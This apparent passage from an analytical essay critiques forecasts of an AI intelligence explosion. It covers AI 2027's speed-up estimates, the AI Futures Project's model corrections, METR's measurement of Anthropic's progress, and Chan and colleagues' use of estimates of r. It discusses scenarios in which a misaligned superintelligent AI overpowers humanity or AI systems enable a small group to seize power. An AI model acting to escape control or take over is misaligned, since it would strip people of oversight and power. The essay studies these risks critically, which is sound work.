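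The third method takes the answer from the five-person survey that Forethought also used, doubles it to convert it to software progress, and multiplies by 2.5 because every AI would be as good as the best human. This gives 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the second and third methods agreed, and chose 25. But both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of their friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the agreement does not test that factor.

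The step to 250 also relies on answers from the same eight people. Their median answer was that differences in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, make a company staffed entirely by its best researchers 3.25 times faster than one staffed by median researchers. Two more jumps of that size multiply the speed-up by about ten. To reach the last figure, 2,000, Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the step to superintelligence as 1.25 times as large as the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher. That would multiply the speed-up by about 18, but they lower the factor to eight because they expect r to fall.

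The value of r is also a judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes ten years' worth of research to reach an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to reach a superhuman one. In that second step, cumulative effort rises from 10 to 15 years, or 0.6 doublings, while the value of the AI's work rises fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. If the second step took ten years, r would be 2.3.

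The simulation turns these guesses into dates, but it holds the speed-ups fixed and so leaves out their uncertainty. The second method's 90% interval for the superhuman researcher's speed-up runs from 8 to 139. With the median human-only times and the same proportional increases at later milestones, getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about 10 months if that speed-up is 25, about 25 months if it is 8, and about four months if it is 139.

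The scenario requires an intelligence explosion, and the resulting AI must also be misaligned and able to overpower everyone else. The forecast gives explicit timing for the explosion but little empirical support for it. The project consulted professional forecasters, whose median estimate for the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher was one year, compared with about four months in the model. Kokotajlo and colleagues also state that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median was somewhat later. A reader who takes the scenario's dates as a central forecast therefore gives them more weight than Kokotajlo and colleagues did.

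Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* praises the scenario's detail but suggests it would have been better with a list of the activities that make up AI research, since a 2,500-fold speed-up would be enormous. Without such a list, it is hard to say which activities would have to become thousands of times faster and which could be skipped.

### Mistakes found and forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project published a separate model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. According to its *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland changed the model in May 2025 after outside feedback, which moved the predicted date noticeably but not greatly later. The project made a larger correction in December, when it replaced both models with a single one.

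While building the new model, the modellers found that the old timelines model had accidentally assumed that software does not get harder to improve, so if AI doubled research productivity, software would progress twice as fast forever. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived, and it left out experiment compute. With median inputs, the new model predicted the superhuman coder in December 2031 instead of January 2027. About two years of the five-year difference came from a smaller effect of early automation, and one came from including experiment compute.

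The new model also changes what happens afterwards, which now depends mainly on whether AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments, improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with taste as the only source of progress, each takes 1.2 times as long. Ten doublings would therefore take about three times as long as the first doubling alone in *AI 2027*, compared with 26 times as long in the new model.

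So in the median case, taste alone does not produce self-sustaining acceleration, although growth in computing power and better coding still speed up progress. In 38% of the simulations, successive doublings get faster. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland raised this to 30% to allow for factors such as AI that helps to build chips.

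METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's complexity. The model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. One of the 33, on which nobody has good data, governs whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete is easier than the last. Changing it could move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

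The modellers largely accepted this point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what task length would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite length would. They gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the gain grows from 1 to 19 in 21 months, which puts full automation around May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

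| Revision | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coding 3 to 5 years later than in the *AI 2027* model | Corrected treatment of early automation |
| April 2026 | Automated coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, previously late 2029) and mid-2030 (Lifland, previously early 2032) | Faster growth in task length |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | New measures based on programmers' speed and on revenue |
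| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

These dates changed because of judgement as well as data. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the task length required for automated coding from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. The August revision also added the time needed to retrain a model before a new algorithm can help with research, which made very fast take-offs less likely, as the theory of generation time implies.

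### From one measurement to a call for a pause

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. It called for an industry-wide pause because companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher and China could probably steal the method for training one.

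METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the increase is due to AI, which means AI speeds up progress about 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of their model in which AI provides that speed-up in November 2026. In these runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027.

The first paragraph of the post gives METR's caveats, including the range from 1.3 to 3 and the tentative 80%, but they influence the calculation much less. At the bottom of METR's range, with the same 80% share, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.24.

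Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs, the model had also put the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 at less than 4%. When a noisy measurement conflicts with a model, the usual response is to shift the estimate part of the way toward the measurement. Suppose the model gives a 4% chance that the true figure is 1.7 and a 96% chance that it is 1.2, and METR's evidence is five times as likely in the first case. The chance that the figure is 1.7 then rises to about 17%, whereas keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats that figure as certain.

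Lifland and colleagues could answer that the surprise discredits the model, not the measurement. They tried to find out where the model went wrong and reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of these assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further. The early date therefore does not depend entirely on the filtered model, though most of the extrapolations use the same few measurements from Anthropic.

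Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes two steps in the argument. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that this alone would make progress 1.24 times faster. A total speed-up of 1.9 times would then leave a factor of about 1.5 to explain.

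The contribution of AI labour could be smaller still. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep using its latest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates from these answers that the models make labour about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only slightly higher.

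The other weak point is the step from AI research to other fields. METR's evidence concerns progress towards automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but argue that AI will then lack data from other fields. METR's measurement is not evidence against that argument.

A call for a pause does not depend on every step of the takeover argument. If a misaligned superhuman researcher would be dangerous in itself, a substantial chance of one in 2027 is reason enough for strong precautions, whether or not it quickly becomes superhuman at everything. Forecasts of an imminent takeover require much more. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano predicted a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. One company's doubled pace of progress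 on benchmarks cannot support that date without further premises about what the next models will be able and inclined to do.

### What Chan and colleagues borrow

Chan and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that a coherent path to a software-driven explosion fits the existing evidence, and they give no probability. From this they argue that society might not adapt in time, that people might lose control of AI, and that a state or company might escape the checks on its power.

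Their most striking number, a tenfold rise in pace within about a year and a half of full automation, follows from Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r. Those estimates came with several warnings, some of which were reported more faithfully than others when the estimates were reused.

| Warning about the estimates of r | In the main text of Chan and colleagues | In their notes and supplement |
|---|---|---|
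| The 90% intervals run from 0.38 to 3.21 across the three subfields | Calls the uncertainty substantial, without figures | Gives the intervals |
| r is lower on a fixed stock of chips, perhaps a third as high | Assumes that no other bottleneck emerges | Says that r would be lower, without a figure |
| A λ of 1.40 is unrealistic | Not mentioned | Uses 1.40 without comment |
| Publications are a poor measure of research effort | Mentions limited data | Explains the problem |
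| Training efficiency may not translate into more researchers | Mentions stylised assumptions | Explains the problem |

Most of the warnings are retained, but someone who reads only the main text sees central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, all comfortably above the threshold of 1. The missing details matter because Ho and Whitfill's simple correction for a fixed stock of chips would bring all three estimates below 1, and progress would fade. The tenfold calculation fairly illustrates what an r of 1.39 would mean, but it is weak evidence that progress would accelerate radically.

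Chan and colleagues cite the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and others, which shows that fast enough automation could in principle cause an explosion even if there are tasks that AI cannot do. They note that the model covers both software and hardware, but they don't mention that it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the work of AI and people. That assumption rules out from the start any ceiling that such tasks might impose.

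None of this undermines the central recommendation that governments find out how far companies have automated their research. That requires only a realistic possibility of an explosion, and better information is most valuable when the estimates are poor. Chan and colleagues also ask policymakers to consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, and to weigh them against the drawbacks of delay and the risk that a government would use them to favour one company. These limits need a stronger case than gathering information does, because they could do more harm.

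Chan and colleagues draw on *AI-Enabled Coups*, the 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They cite its point that automating key state functions could reduce the number of people a would-be ruler has to win over. A general who needs 10,000 soldiers can fail if they refuse to obey, but this check disappears if AI systems do the soldiers' work.

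That mechanism depends on what AI can do and whose orders it follows, so it would work just as well if AI took 20 years to reach the necessary level. Acceleration matters more for a different route to power, in which a few people have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. An explosion could make a lead of months decisive, but only if rivals did not accelerate too. An r below 1 would weaken this second route but barely affect the first. Chan and colleagues say only that both routes "could" happen, and they place the automation of the state in the longer run.

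The table compares the inputs of the four models with what the arguments built on them need.

| Model | Inputs from data | Inputs from judgement | Output | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Growth of chips and algorithms | Compute needed for human-level AI, gap between partial and full automation | Human-level AI in 2040 | Fast progress |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Small surveys of researchers | Human-only times, most speed-ups, r | Superintelligence about a year after automated coding | An explosion and misaligned AI |
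| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures on automation | Share of the speed-up due to AI, growth of research taste | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI that is dangerous soon |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Ho and Whitfill's estimates, recent software progress | Effective researchers rise in proportion to software quality | Tenfold pace in about 17 months | A realistic possibility of an explosion |

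### Efficiency in, intelligence out

Takeover arguments usually end with an AI that can out-plan, out-hack or out-persuade its opponents. Most estimates of r measure efficiency, so they describe what Ord calls a labour explosion and leave out gains in ability.

Kokotajlo and Lifland recognise the problem and argue that it makes the usual estimates too low. Davidson doubles r to account for improved capability, but they think the adjustment should be larger. They suggest also measuring progress by how much compute an old algorithm would need to match a new one. Sometimes no amount may be enough, just as Magnus Carlsen, they write, could study chess for billions of years and still not play as well as the best chess programs.

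This is a good reason to think that efficiency leaves something out, but it does not show how fast the missing part grows. The AI Futures Project's use of research taste is an improvement, because taste is a testable form of ability. But this is taste for AI experiments, and the project itself describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

In the *AI 2027* forecast, that conversion is a single guess, although it is the part of the model that matters most to a takeover, and it has the least evidence behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many research skills to transfer, so they suppose that extending superintelligence from AI research to every cognitive task takes about half as much improvement as the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher. With other adjustments, they put the whole final stage at 1.5 such steps, with an 80% interval from 0.3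 to 7.5. Under their formula for diminishing returns and the ten- and five-year assumptions above, 1.5 steps take about 80 years of human research and 7.5 steps take about 15,000 years.

### Bottlenecks that act together

Chan and colleagues consider diminishing returns, compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes in turn, and find that none of them clearly prevents an explosion. This doesn't show that the loop could overcome all of them at once.

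Testing obstacles one at a time can mislead, because two that each leave progress accelerating can together make it fade. In an example with λ = 1.40, suppose first that ideas get harder to find (β = 1.01) but chips are no constraint. Each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. Now suppose instead that ideas never get harder to find, but research needs labour and a fixed amount of experiment compute in equal weights, with an elasticity of 1. Each doubling takes about 62% as long as the last, so progress again accelerates. With both constraints, each doubling takes 1.24 times as long as the last, and progress fades.

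Better research taste can also relieve a shortage of chips, because it makes each experiment more valuable. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this to answer the objection that tasks AI cannot speed up cap the pace of research. Suppose running experiments takes half of the time and AI cannot shorten it. If AI chooses experiments that are each three times as informative, progress can still more than double. The argument is sound, because the objection wrongly assumes that researchers will keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. The size of the gain depends on how much better than the best human an AI can be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess at least 1,000 times, mainly because they see no sign of a limit near the top of the human range.

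Popular versions of the argument tend to repeat the reply to the compute objection but leave out the guess behind it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander replies that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But laboratories found those algorithms while their stock of chips was growing quickly, so we can't tell from their record what researchers would achieve with a fixed stock.

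### The modellers' defence

The AI Futures Project states that only some of its model inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It argues that everyone with a view about the future of AI relies on such guesses, and that a model makes them visible. Readers can change an input they dislike and see whether the conclusion depends on it. The project also thinks that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

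The accidental assumption about diminishing returns is good evidence for this defence. The modellers had not realised they were making it, but they could find and correct it because it was in an equation. Someone who merely asserted that AI research would soon lead to runaway progress might have made the same mistake without anybody noticing.

Explicit forecasts can also be graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. A critic quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts replied that the average made the scenario look too accurate, since by the forecasters' own estimate the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the scenario's authors answered that revenue at leading AI companies had since risen above the prediction. By November,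 Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, the grade for the speed-up, which matters most to the loop, had changed from very late to early, and that change reflects the difficulty of measuring the speed-up as much as the quality of the forecast.

The defence works less well when a precise output hides how little went into it. Lifland has guarded against this by adjusting the models' results. The *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for mistakes not yet found. Kokotajlo trusts the later model less on what happens after automation than on when automation arrives. In December 2025 he wrote that disputes about how to model a take-off mattered more than evidence about any input. METR's assessment has since moved the expected start of the loop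 by a year or more, but it did not measure how research taste grows beyond the human range.
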